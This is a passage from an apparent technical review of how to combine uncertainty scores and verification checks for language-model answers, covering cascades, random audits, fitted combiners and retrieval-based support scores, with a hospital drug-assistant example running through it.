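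Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated this with two image classifiers. The first was trained to recognize all the categories in ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. The second was larger, but it was trained on all the dog pictures and only a few percent of the others. The confidence rule, which used only the first model's confidence, sent the second model pictures of other things, which it handled badly. A rule that compared the two models' confidences did better, mostly by sending the second model dog pictures. When the second model had trained on all the pictures, the comparison offered little benefit.

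They identify two other cases where confidence alone is not enough. One is noisy labels: if the recorded answers to some questions are random, both models do no better than chance on them, but the first model's low confidence still triggers a call to the larger one. The other is a shift between training and use. In their test, some categories had 500 training pictures and others only 50, while the test set had equal numbers of each. The larger model did better on the rare categories, but the first model's confidence did not reflect this advantage.

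Comparing both confidences requires running the second model on every question, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict from the first model's output whether the second model would do better. It beat the confidence rule in all three cases. But when they added 8% of the other pictures to the dog specialist's training data, the specialist's advantage became harder to predict, and one version of the network fitted its training data well but did badly on new pictures. If the second model's errors are unpredictable, a learned rule can do no better than the confidence rule.

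The same reasoning applies to a check that only passes or fails an answer. Suppose the medicines reference has little information on children's doses, so a search passes 90% of right answers about them and 70% of wrong ones. By the formula above, the search is worth at most 0.32, which is less than its cost of 0.5. The assistant should therefore never search for a child's dose, however doubtful the answer, unless it finds a better source.

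### Cascades of language models

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, compare cascades with routing, which chooses a model from the question alone. They show that a fixed threshold on the latest answer's estimated quality gives the best cascade only under restrictive conditions. Apart from technical assumptions, each model's cost and the expected quality of the models still to run must not vary between questions, and the expected quality of a chain of models must equal that of its last model.

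They also conclude that a cascade is worth its cost only if seeing an answer reveals much more about its quality than the question did. Otherwise it is cheaper to pick a suitable model at the start. They tested this by adding varying amounts of random noise to the true quality of five models' answers and using the result as the quality estimate. They scored each method by the area under its quality-cost curve, where higher is better. With little noise, a threshold cascade scored 82.3, routing 81.2 and a blind mix of the models 69.2. With a lot of noise, the cascade dropped to 69.5, almost the same as the blind mix, while routing scored 71.3.

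A perfect check doesn't guarantee a good cascade either. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, Dekoninck and colleagues judged each attempted fix by running the benchmark's own tests. With ten models, the threshold cascade scored 38.5, a blind mix scored 40.5, and their optimized cascade scored 53.2. Because the verdict is only pass or fail, a threshold can either accept every fix or require a pass. Requiring a pass presumably means paying to run all ten models on every bug that none of them can fix. The optimized cascade can stop when further models are unlikely to help, much as the assistant refuses without checking when p is below 0.62.

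*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) tests this kind of early refusal. Letting the small models in a cascade decline questions, instead of leaving that decision to the last model, cut average cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while refusals rose by 4.1%. Some of the reduction in errors may come from answering fewer questions.

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) chose the best sequences and thresholds for cascades drawn from a pool of eight models, using nine confidence scores on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over choosing a single model. Allowing more than two models did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

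Bouchard also splits the advantage of deferring by score over deferring at random into two AUROC terms. Averaged over all deferral rates, the difference in accuracy works out as

π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½).

Here π₁ and π₂ are the accuracies of the two models, and A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs of the first model's score for predicting whether the first and second models, respectively, are right. If the models are right 70% and 90% of the time and A₁ is 0.8, the advantage is 6.3 percentage points when the score is unrelated to the second model's errors (A₂ = 0.5). It falls to 3.6 points when the score predicts both models' errors equally well (A₂ = 0.8), because many of the deferred questions are hard for both models. This may be why longer cascades rarely helped. When Bouchard simulated accurate scores that reflected only the current model's errors, allowing more than two models improved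 accuracy on four of the five benchmarks.

If errors are expensive enough, it can be better to skip the cheap model. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that sending every question straight to the large model Qwen3 235B beat the cascades once a mistake cost more than $0.10, provided the cost of waiting time was low enough. Among the cascades, the best first model was Llama 3.1 405B, which was unimpressive on its own but better at detecting its own wrong answers.

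### Calling a second model only for doubtful answers

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a two-threshold rule that uses agreement among a model's own samples to decide whether to consult a second model. They first asked how much more one could learn from the samples alone. A model answered each question once at a low temperature and ten more times at a high one. A separate program scored how strongly each of the ten high-temperature answers implied each of the others, giving a 10 × 10 table. Semantic entropy and similar methods condense such a table into one number.

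To estimate the best possible result, Xue and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the whole table whether the low-temperature answer was wrong. They did this for three models on two question sets, and in each case the best existing method came close to the trained network. This is only an estimate, since a larger network or more training data might do better. But the result suggests that cleverer formulas for self-consistency would improve detection only slightly.

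The estimated ceiling rose when the network also received a table comparing the first model's answers with ten answers from a second model, even when the second model was weaker. A weighted average of the mean distance among the first model's answers and their mean distance from the second model's answers came close to the new ceiling.

Computing that average requires calling the second model for every question. The two-threshold rule calls it for only some of them:

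1. Compute the mean distance among the first model's ten answers.
2. If it is below a lower threshold, accept the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, mark the answer as wrong.
3. Otherwise, draw ten answers from the second model, and accept the first model's answer if the mean distance between the two sets is below a third threshold.

The operator sets the thresholds so that a chosen share of questions reaches step 3. Different pairs of thresholds give different trade-offs, so Xue and colleagues picked the best pairs on validation data before computing AUROC.

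They used five models, each serving as the second model for the other four, for a total of 20 pairs. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the strongest was Llama-3-70B. Each test used 400 questions, with 400 more for choosing thresholds. The table lists the largest gain in AUROC over self-consistency, and the share of questions that had to be sent to the second model to get a given part of that gain. These figures are for Llama-3-70B as the second model, averaged over the other four.

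| Question set | Largest gain in AUROC | Calls for 70% of gain | Calls for 80% | Calls for 90% | Calls for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 62.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 53.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 52.0% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

To keep 95% of the gain, the rule could skip between 13.5% and 28% of the calls. Xue and colleagues describe this as high performance at very low cost, which seems too generous. If the rule chose questions at random, the gain should be roughly proportional to the number of calls, so 95% of the gain would take about 95% of the calls. Choosing doubtful questions is clearly better, especially if an operator will accept 70% of the gain. But having a 70-billion-parameter model check a 7-billion-parameter one on 72% of questions still adds about seven times the computation used for the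 smaller model's samples.

When the second model was stronger, AUROC generally kept rising with the number of calls. At the maximum number of calls, every question reaches step 3, where only the distance between the two models' answers counts. Using the first model's self-consistency therefore saved calls but did not improve the final ranking.

With a weaker second model, such as Llama-2-13b checking Llama-3-70B, AUROC rose at first and then fell as the calls increased. In these cases the hybrid did beat both of its parts. AUROC later fell because step 3 discards the self-consistency score after using it to select the question. Xue and colleagues did this to avoid tuning another weight. A rule that kept both scores and weighted them well would not get worse as it received more information.

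### Deciding when to search

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to decide when to search for documents while judging whether claims are true or false. The method computes two uncertainty signals before any search. The first, certainty, is usually the gap between the model's probabilities for "true" and "false". For the second, consistency, the model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false. A separate program estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and less contradiction means higher consistency.

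If certainty and consistency are both high, the system gives its verdict without searching. If certainty is high but consistency is low, it searches for evidence on the point where the explanations conflict most. If only consistency is high, the model first states what information it lacks and then searches for that. If both are low, the system starts a longer investigation with repeated searches. This is a hybrid rule because it combines uncertainty signals with searches, and the signals determine both whether to run a check and which type to run.

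With GPT-4o, the system had a higher F1 score (a measure that balances missed claims against false alarms) than four other fact-checking systems on all three benchmarks. The closest competitor, FIRE, uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to search. On false claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the system scored 0.62 and FIRE scored 0.58. On false claims in HoVER, where checking a claim requires combining several facts, the scores were 0.76 and 0.66. But these tests used only 187 and 190 claims, so the 0.04 difference on SciFact could easily be due to chance. With some other models, FIRE did better on false claims.

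The systems also searched in different ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the routing. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues changed only the confidence signal, and their signal still did better than stated confidence. They report that this made searching more efficient, but they don't count the searches, so it's unknown how many were avoided.

The benefit of merging the two signals is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues write that the combination, a harmonic mean, was consistently the best calibrated, but in 10 of the 15 cases one of the two signals alone had a lower calibration error. In nine of those, that signal was consistency. The combination did beat stated confidence for every model and benchmark. However, the routing uses a four-way split instead of the harmonic mean, and there is some evidence that the split is useful. For claims with high certainty and low consistency,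 the targeted search scored 0.02 to 0.12 higher than the longer investigation on all three benchmarks.

### Errors outside the doubtful middle

Each of these rules accepts its most confident answers unchecked, so it can't catch the errors among them. In an example from Xue and colleagues, Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks as the original singer of "Fool (If You Think It's Over)" in nine of ten samples, while the second model correctly named Chris Rea all ten times. The mean distance among the first model's answers was 0.18, and the distance between the two models' answers was 0.92. Any rule that treats 0.18 as safe will accept the wrong answer without consulting the second model, whose disagreement would have exposed the error.

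Accepting some errors unchecked can be the right decision. In the previous section's example of a risk floor, 400 answers had zero semantic entropy and 40 of them were wrong, so p = 0.9. Checking all 400 would turn 32 of the errors into refusals, saving 8 units each, or 256 in total. But the hospital would lose 200 units on the searches and another 72 by refusing 36 right answers, which would leave it 16 units worse off.

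This changes if the assistant is overconfident. If it assigns 0.95 to answers of which only 80% are right, it accepts them at an expected loss of 2 each, when checking would have reduced that to 1.38. Accepting answers like those in Ding's data, where GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time despite high agreement, would give the hospital an expected loss of 4.8 each, more than twice the loss from refusing them. If the system checks only answers with middling confidence, its checks never measure how often its confident answers are wrong, so the mistake can continue indefinitely.

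The remedy is to check a random share of the confident answers, although this catches few errors directly. Suppose the assistant accepts 1,000 answers with a calibrated confidence of 0.95, so 50 are wrong, and it searches the reference to check a random 5% of them. On average, the 50 searches catch only 2 of the 50 errors (4%) and wrongly refuse about 5 right answers. Overall, the checks raise the total loss by 18.5.

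Random checks are useful mainly for estimating the error rate. The search isn't accurate enough to give a good estimate from 50 answers. It would fail about 7 of them if the confidence is calibrated and about 12 if only 80% of the answers are right, and those two counts are hard to tell apart. If the pharmacist reviews the 50 answers instead, she would expect to find 2.5 errors in the first case and 10 in the second. An alarm set to go off at six or more errors would be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case.

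The pharmacist's reviews cost 2 units per answer reviewed, or 100 for every 1,000 answers. If the confidence is calibrated, the errors they prevent save 25, leaving a net cost of 75. If only 80% of the answers are right, the savings cover the cost of the reviews. The hospital can then start searching for all such answers, which saves another 620 over the next 1,000. Even if the discovery is useful only for those 1,000, the reviews are worthwhile when the chance of such overconfidence is above roughly 11%.

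These random checks also let a system adjust its thresholds as it runs. Kiyani and colleagues check every answer whose score is in the middle range and a small random share of the others. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, use the same scheme with a hybrid score. They use logistic regression to combine a verifier model's score with the agreement among several candidate answers, and run an expensive, fully reliable check when the combined score is in the middle range. They too point out that without random checks, a system whose threshold is too permissive could keep accepting wrong answers and get no evidence that the threshold needs correcting.

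Both methods weight each finding in inverse proportion to the chance of making it. Suppose the operator wants at most 10% of wrong answers to be accepted unchecked, and the system checks 5% of its confident answers. A wrong answer found in the middle lowers the acceptance threshold by 0.1 steps. One found among the confident answers raises it by 0.9/0.05 = 18 steps, because it represents about 20 such errors, most of them unchecked. These movements balance when 10% of wrong answers are above the threshold. Checking confident answers less often takes less work, but each error found then moves the threshold further, so the threshold fluctuates more unless the steps are very small.

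When a random check finds an error, Kiyani and colleagues' method rejects the answer, while Hajihashemi and Shen's lets the acceptance stand and only updates the thresholds. A hospital would want to withdraw the wrong dose. It could also check some kinds of question more often, such as those about drugs whose safe and dangerous doses are close together. The weighting still works as long as every confident answer has a known, nonzero chance of being checked.

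## Learning the combination from labelled answers

The worked examples so far assumed that the distribution of each score among right and wrong answers was known. A real hospital would have to estimate these distributions from graded answers. A rule fitted to enough graded answers comes close to the best possible rule, but one fitted to too few can do worse than a plain average of the scores, or even the best single score.

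### Fitting a combiner

Each graded answer supplies K scores, s₁ to s_K, and a label y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Logistic regression turns the scores into a probability p, using the log-odds formula given earlier, and picks the weights θ that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(θ₁² + … + θ_K²).

The first part is large when the rule gives a low probability to what actually happened. The second part is *regularisation*, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero so that chance patterns in a small sample have less influence. If all scores have the same spread and λ is very large, each weight becomes proportional to the gap in that score between right and wrong answers, regardless of how the scores are correlated. Heavy regularisation then gives nearly the same ranking as an average of the scores weighted by quality.

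A decision tree splits the labelled answers into groups by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the confidence is above 0.8. It then estimates a new answer's chance of being right as the share of right answers in its group. A tree can learn that a search matters only for confident answers, but with 100 labels each group is small. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it.

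The labels usually come from an answer key. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package in which the user supplies questions with ideal answers, a grader marks the model's responses, and an optimiser searches for the weights that score best on AUROC or another chosen measure. If the user provides no grader, the answering model marks its own responses against the key. Marking with a key is much easier than judging without one, but grading errors still end up in the labels.

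A combiner looks better on the answers used to fit it than on new ones, so it should be tested on held-out answers. When labels are scarce, cross-validation is a common substitute. It splits the data into five parts, fits the combiner on four, scores the fifth, and rotates until every answer has a score from a combiner fitted without its label. If one of the scores comes from a trained probe, the probe needs separate labels too, a step that Phillips and colleagues skipped.

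In a small example from Kaliaperumal (2026), *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, answered 100 school maths problems by majority vote over four samples and got 62 right. Regularised logistic regression combined seven scores, including the winning answer's share of the votes, its agreement with a verifier's choice, and the length of the samples. With five-fold cross-validation, AUROC was 0.833. Of the 50 answers with the highest combined scores, 47 were right, compared with 6 of the next 25 and 9 of the last 25. The rule therefore separated the top half from the rest well but did not usefully order the rest.

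With 62 right and 38 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.833 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than most gains that studies of combiners report. Kaliaperumal designed the analysis after seeing the results and calls it exploratory. Kaliaperumal also reports no AUROC for any single score, so the vote share alone might have done just as well.

### Why equal weights can beat fitted ones

For the bell-curve scores from earlier, with separations of 1.5 and 1.0 and no within-class correlation, the ideal weights give an AUROC of 0.899, equal weights give 0.894, and the stronger score alone gives 0.856. Fitted weights differ randomly from the ideal ones, which lowers the AUROC. With 100 labelled answers, half of them correct, the average loss is about 0.0025 by a standard large-sample approximation. Fitted weights are then slightly better than equal weights, but with fewer than about 55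 labels, equal weights are better.

The number of labels in the rarer class matters most. If only 7 of the 100 labelled answers are wrong, the loss from fitting rises to roughly 0.0065, more than the 0.0045 that fitting could gain over equal weights. A hospital whose assistant is usually right would need to grade many more answers, or deliberately collect more wrong ones and then correct the base rate.

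The loss from estimating weights also grows with the number of scores. Suppose the hospital adds 17 worthless scores to the two good ones. Weights fitted to 100 balanced labels without regularisation would give an AUROC of about 0.85, no better than the stronger score alone. Equal weights would do far worse, at 0.66, because each worthless score would count as much as a good one. Equal weights are therefore safe only if someone has already removed the bad scores.

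Economists have studied this trade-off for decades because they often have to decide how to weight several forecasts of the same quantity. A 1989 review by Clemen covered more than two hundred articles and concluded, according to *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (2021), that the simple average should be the benchmark. Stock and Watson later combined forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries and again found simple methods among the best. In 2004 they coined the term *forecast combination puzzle* for this pattern, in which simple averages often outperform optimised weights that should do better in theory.

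Estimation error is the best-known explanation. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises Smith and Wallis's argument that a simple average can beat estimated weights when the ideal weights are close to equal, because estimating them adds noise for little gain. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a related problem: estimated weights are random, so using them to combine unbiased forecasts can introduce bias and increase the variance. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) examines the tests used to compare forecasts. When two combinations use the same forecasts with different weights, noise from the underlying forecasting models can hide even large differences between the combinations. Failing to find an advantage for fitted weights is then weak evidence that there is none.

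Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that it also matters whether combining can help at all. In one example, one forecast uses the only relevant variable and the other ignores it. If that variable contributes as much variance as the noise, averaging raises the long-run squared error by 25% compared with the better forecast alone. In another example, two independent variables each contribute as much variance as the noise, and each forecast uses a different one. Averaging then lowers the error by 25%.

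Finding the best weights is also harder than matching the best single forecast. Qian and colleagues cite results on the unavoidable extra error for each goal with K forecasts and T observations. The extra error from matching the best forecast shrinks like log(K)/T. It is larger for finding the best weights, where it shrinks like K log(1 + T/K)/T when T is larger than K².

In simulations by Qian and colleagues, the simple average got worse when they added a useless forecast or an exact copy of an existing one. It did comparatively well when they had first discarded most of the weak forecasts. In one setting, regression weights had 1.7% more error than the simple average with the top 10% of candidate models, and 15.1% more with the top 80%. Published studies often start from forecasts that experts have already screened, which may explain part of the simple average's reputation. Qian and colleagues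 also suspect publication bias, since researchers have little reason to emphasise the simple average when it fails.

The choice is harder when the data change over time. When the process behind the simulated data changed twice, regression weights fitted to the whole history had 2.6% more error than the simple average. Fitting the weights to only the 20 most recent observations avoided outdated data, but the sample was so small that the error was 64% higher than the simple average's, with a large standard error. The hospital would face the same problem after updating its language model, because its old labels would be paired with the old model's scores and new labels take time to collect.

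Qian and colleagues solve this by treating the simple average as one more candidate. Their method computes the simple average, a regression combination and a combination that tracks the best single forecast, then gradually shifts weight to whichever has done best. In theory, it does nearly as well as the best of them. The hospital could similarly use validation answers to choose among the best single score, the simple average and the fitted rule.

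### Nineteen scores and 100 labels

For language models too, averaging works better in some cases and fitted weights work better in others. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) combined up to 19 scores using 100 labelled answers in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for refusing answers at random and 1 for refusing them in the best possible order. "Rescaled" means that all scores have the same mean and spread, and "calibrated" means that the labels were used to convert each score to a probability.

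| Method | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Mean of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mean of rescaled scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model, rescaled scores | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Linear model, calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree, calibrated scores | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

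The mean of rescaled scores, which needs no right/wrong labels, gave the best result for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA. A linear model could have matched that mean by weighting every score equally, so its lower result of 0.77 is probably due to estimation error. On GSM8K, the mean was worse than the best single score for both language models, while the linear models beat it.

Bakman and colleagues report gains of up to 0.06 over the best single score, but that figure comes from choosing the best of 17 combining methods after seeing the results. If the linear model on calibrated scores had been chosen in advance, it would have gained 0.04, 0, 0.03 and 0.03. The scores include token probabilities, agreement among samples, internal activations and the model's checks of its own answers, but none uses a separate source of evidence.

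### Thirty wins out of 32

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) is the largest test of fitted combiners. Bouchard and Chauhan's tuned average had already done well on short answers, although the best individual score varied a lot between datasets. The newer study tested whether the advantage holds with fewer labels, related datasets and longer outputs.

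It used four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and nine datasets. Five contain 1,000 short-answer questions each: two on maths, two on general facts (HotpotQA and SimpleQA) and one on reading comprehension (DROP). Two contain programming problems. For the last two, the models wrote paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms, and the researchers scored each claim separately. The main test pooled the two programming datasets, giving 32 combinations of model and task.

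Each model produced ten extra samples per question. For short answers, the researchers combined 19 scores, which covered token probabilities, agreement among the samples, mixtures of the two, and two checks in which the model assessed its own answer. They split the data at random 25 times, each time fitting on 70% and testing on 30%. They compared four ways to combine the scores: a weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting.

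The best of the four had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 cases. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash on one of the maths sets and GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA. The largest gain was about 0.07, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on maths.

A user of this method must choose a combiner before seeing the test results, but Chauhan and colleagues describe no separate validation step for choosing among the four. Their baseline has the same advantage, because they also chose the best single score on the test data. The next table keeps that baseline but fixes the combiner in advance. Its counts and averages come from the published AUROCs, which are given to two decimals, so some small differences appear as ties.

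| Combiner | Better than best single score | Equal | Worse | Average gain in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 | 0.013 |
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 | 0.017 |
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 | 0.023 |
| Gradient boosting | 19 | 6 | 7 | 0.010 |
| Best of the four | 29 | 2 | 1 | 0.026 |

The main claim still holds under this check, but the gains are smaller. An operator who always used logistic regression would have gained a little under 0.02 on average, and more compared with a single score chosen without the test data. Chauhan and colleagues also note that finding the best single score already requires labelled answers, which can be used to train a combiner too. But the combiner needs all the scores at run time, which adds little computation for an operator who already draws ten samples and a lot for one who would otherwise use only token probabilities.

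The weighted average levelled off at 100 to 200 labels. Logistic regression usually needed 200 to 300 on short answers, and up to 500 on some datasets. The two tree-based methods kept improving for longer, and with more labels the random forest often performed best, though gradient boosting sometimes got slightly worse. A single decision tree did poorly in Bakman and colleagues' test. The random forest probably did better because averaging many trees removes much of the noise of a single one.

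These label counts may not apply to models that are nearly always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93% of the HotpotQA questions right, so 100 labelled answers would include about 7 wrong answers, and even the full 700 only about 49.

Calibration improved much more than ranking. The best combiner had a lower calibration error than any individual score in 29 of the 32 cases, but most of this improvement seems to come from fitting the scores to labels rather than from combining them. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average, tuned only for ranking, had a calibration error of 0.42, compared with 0.08 for logistic regression. Fitting a logistic regression to one score would probably have corrected much of its calibration error too.

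### Which scores the combiner needs

Combining only the six token-probability scores hardly helped. The combination beat the best of the six in only 11 of 20 short-answer cases. All six summarise the same token probabilities from a single answer, so their errors are likely to be strongly correlated.

A combiner restricted to black-box scores, which need only the model's text, beat the best black-box score in 19 of 20 cases. It beat the best score of any kind in only 10, and its AUROC was on average 0.03 lower than that of the combiner using the full set of scores. The full combiner gained the same amount over the best single score in those cases. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that black-box combiners are nearly as good as the full set, but the size of this gap suggests they are not.

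The black-box combiner fell furthest short of the full one for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the OpenR1-Math problems, scoring 0.785 against 0.902. The best single signal there was the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether its own answer was right, which scored 0.86. The black-box combiner didn't have access to that probability, which probably explains much of the difference.

On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the black-box combiner instead beats the full one, 0.857 to 0.822. Overfitting may be a cause, since the full combiner had 19 scores and only about 49 wrong answers to learn from. But the single scores in the same table are inconsistent. The best black-box score has an AUROC of 0.828, while the best score overall has only 0.818. The overall set includes every black-box score, so this can't happen if both figures are the best results on the same test answers. The two rows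 may come from different subsets of answers or different runs, or the researchers may have chosen the best score in another way. They don't explain the inconsistency, so the 0.035 difference between the combiners is weak evidence that fewer scores work better.

Grading errors add to the uncertainty on this dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers, and two people checked a sample of 400. They agreed with each other on 97.5% of the sample but only 92.5% of its HotpotQA answers. When a model makes only about 70 errors in 1,000 answers, a few disputed labels can shift the AUROC noticeably.

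None of the 19 scores uses documents, executed code or a second model's opinion of the answer. The combiner is at most a borderline hybrid, because its only checks are the model's checks of its own answers. The earlier study by Bouchard and Chauhan allowed other models as judges, but judges consistently did worse than token probabilities and agreement among samples. Both studies show that labels can help merge imperfect scores, but not how much an independent source of evidence would add.

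### Using a combiner on new questions and models

Chauhan and colleagues also trained combiners on one dataset and tested them on a related one, for example from one set of maths problems to the other. The best transferred combiner beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in 2 and lost in 3. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 below that of a combiner trained on the target dataset, and in 13 cases it was no lower.

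They did not test transfer between domains, such as from maths to general facts, or from one answering model to another. Their results for single scores suggest that transfer may be poor. On SimpleQA, average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4o but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a combiner that learned to rely on entropy from GPT-4o's answers would be using a nearly useless score on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the self-check had an AUROC of 0.86 on OpenR1-Math but only 0.64 on SimpleQA.

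The right threshold can change even when a signal still ranks answers well. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers on TriviaQA, then measured the average gap between that target and the share caught. For Llama-3-8B's check of its own answers, the gap was 0.035 with thresholds set on other TriviaQA questions and 0.255 with thresholds set on the maths problems. For semantic entropy, the gap rose only from 0.035 to 0.073.

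Fitted probabilities have the same weakness, which AUROC does not reveal. The transfer test treats HotpotQA and SimpleQA as related datasets, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 93% of one and 31% of the other. If a combiner trained on HotpotQA gives an answer a 0.95 probability of being right, the correct probability for an answer with the same scores on SimpleQA would be only 0.39, even if the scores of right answers are distributed identically in both datasets and so are the scores of wrong answers. The correction to θ₀ described earlier fixes this, and estimating the new base rate takes far fewer labels than refitting all the weights.

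## Results with outside evidence: documents, executed code and independent forecasts

Almost all the scores in the previous section came from the answering model. A document, a test run or an independent forecast can expose errors that the model repeats each time it answers the same question. But to show that combining such a check with the model's confidence helps, a study has to compare the hybrid with each signal alone. If it compares the hybrid only with confidence, any improvement could come entirely from the check.

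### Whether documents support a claim

Many systems search for documents first and give the model the passages along with the question, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. The answer then mixes claims taken from the passages with claims from the model's own memory. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and a supported claim isn't necessarily true. We can write the probability that a claim is true as

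P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported).

Suppose 95% of the hospital assistant's supported claims are true and 40% of its unsupported claims are true. A claim that the passages support with probability 0.9 has a 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895 chance of being true. For a second claim, with a 0.2 probability of support, the chance is 0.51. With the hospital's threshold of 0.8, the assistant accepts the first claim and refuses the second.

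With 0.95 and 0.4 fixed, the formula simplifies to 0.4 + 0.55 × P(supported), so it ranks claims exactly as the support score does. An uncertainty signal can improve the ranking only by changing the two conditional terms from claim to claim. For example, high confidence in a claim without the passages might raise the unsupported term from 0.4 to 0.9. The claim with a 0.2 probability of support would then rise from 0.51 to 0.91 and be accepted, while the claim with a 0.9 probability would rise only from 0.895 to 0.945. The model's confidence in its own memory therefore matters most when the passages probably don't support the claim.

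*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRANQ, a method built on this formula. AlignScore, a separate small model, estimates the probability that the passages support a claim. The answering model has already processed these passages, so the check adds a second model's assessment but no new documents. The two conditional terms come from different uncertainty signals. For short answers, these are semantic entropy for supported claims and a related measure of similarity among samples for unsupported ones. FRANQ uses about 200 labelled answers per question set to convert each signal to a probability, separately for supported and unsupported claims.

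The table shows results for short answers, averaged over four sets of 1,000 factual questions. The measure is again the prediction rejection ratio (0 for refusing at random, 1 for refusing in the best order), here computed up to the point where the system refuses half of the answers.

| Model | Support score alone | Best uncertainty signal alone | FRANQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B | 0.207 | 0.525 | 0.541 |
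| Falcon 3B | 0.372 | 0.464 | 0.477 |
| Llama 8B | 0.224 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.283 |

FRANQ was much better than the support score but only 0.008 to 0.022 better than the best uncertainty signal. The comparison favors that signal because it was picked after the results were known, but Fadeeva and colleagues also chose FRANQ's components by how well they performed. In their separate results for each question set with Llama 3B and Falcon 3B, FRANQ beat every individual signal in 4 of 8 cases.

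Choosing the better signal on each side of the split gains little over using either one throughout, partly because both signals work well on both sides. For Llama 3B's answers with a support score above 0.5, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.781 and the similarity measure had 0.767. Below 0.5, their AUROCs were 0.782 and 0.807.

The split mattered more for long answers, which the researchers divided into individual claims. For each claim, FRANQ uses the probability of its tokens, computed with the passages in the prompt if the claim is supported and without them if it is unsupported. On Llama 3B's unsupported claims, the probability without passages had an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.538 with passages. FRANQ's rejection ratio was higher than the support score's for all four models tested, and higher than the best uncertainty signal's for three. Its area under the precision–recall curve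 for detecting false claims was higher than the best single signal's for only two of the four. For Llama 8B, plain token entropy did better than every version of FRANQ, although according to a caption in the paper, some version of FRANQ always came first.

These long-answer results are noisy because only about 6% of the claims were false, and the two smaller test sets, with 500 claims each, contained fewer than 30 false ones. The prompt also instructed the models to take half of their claims from their own knowledge, which favoured a method that handles unsupported claims well. For Llama 3B, 63% of the claims were unsupported but 91% of all claims were true, so at least 85% of the unsupported claims were true. Refusing every unsupported claim would therefore have removed mostly correct information.

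Fadeeva and colleagues also tested whether the support score works better as a probability or as a yes/no verdict. For the main version of FRANQ, replacing the score with a verdict at 0.5 lowered the rejection ratio from 0.541 to 0.515 on Llama 3B's short answers, and from 0.223 to 0.180 on its long ones. But when they did not convert the uncertainty signals to probabilities, the verdict raised the ratio on short answers from 0.403 to 0.524. The formula mixes the two uncertainty terms in proportion to support, so they must be on the same scale. A yes/no verdict uses only one term for each claim, so a mismatch in scale does less damage.

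In another test, GPT-4o rewrote half of the passages to contain plausible errors, such as wrong dates or names. The support score's rejection ratio for Llama 3B fell to −0.028, slightly worse than refusing at random, because a claim copied from a false passage is still well supported by that passage. Semantic entropy scored 0.447 and FRANQ 0.478. However, the researchers had changed FRANQ for this test to use the probability without passages for supported claims too, after finding that this worked best. An operator would have to know the documents were unreliable before making the same change.

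### Looking up medical terms when the model is unsure

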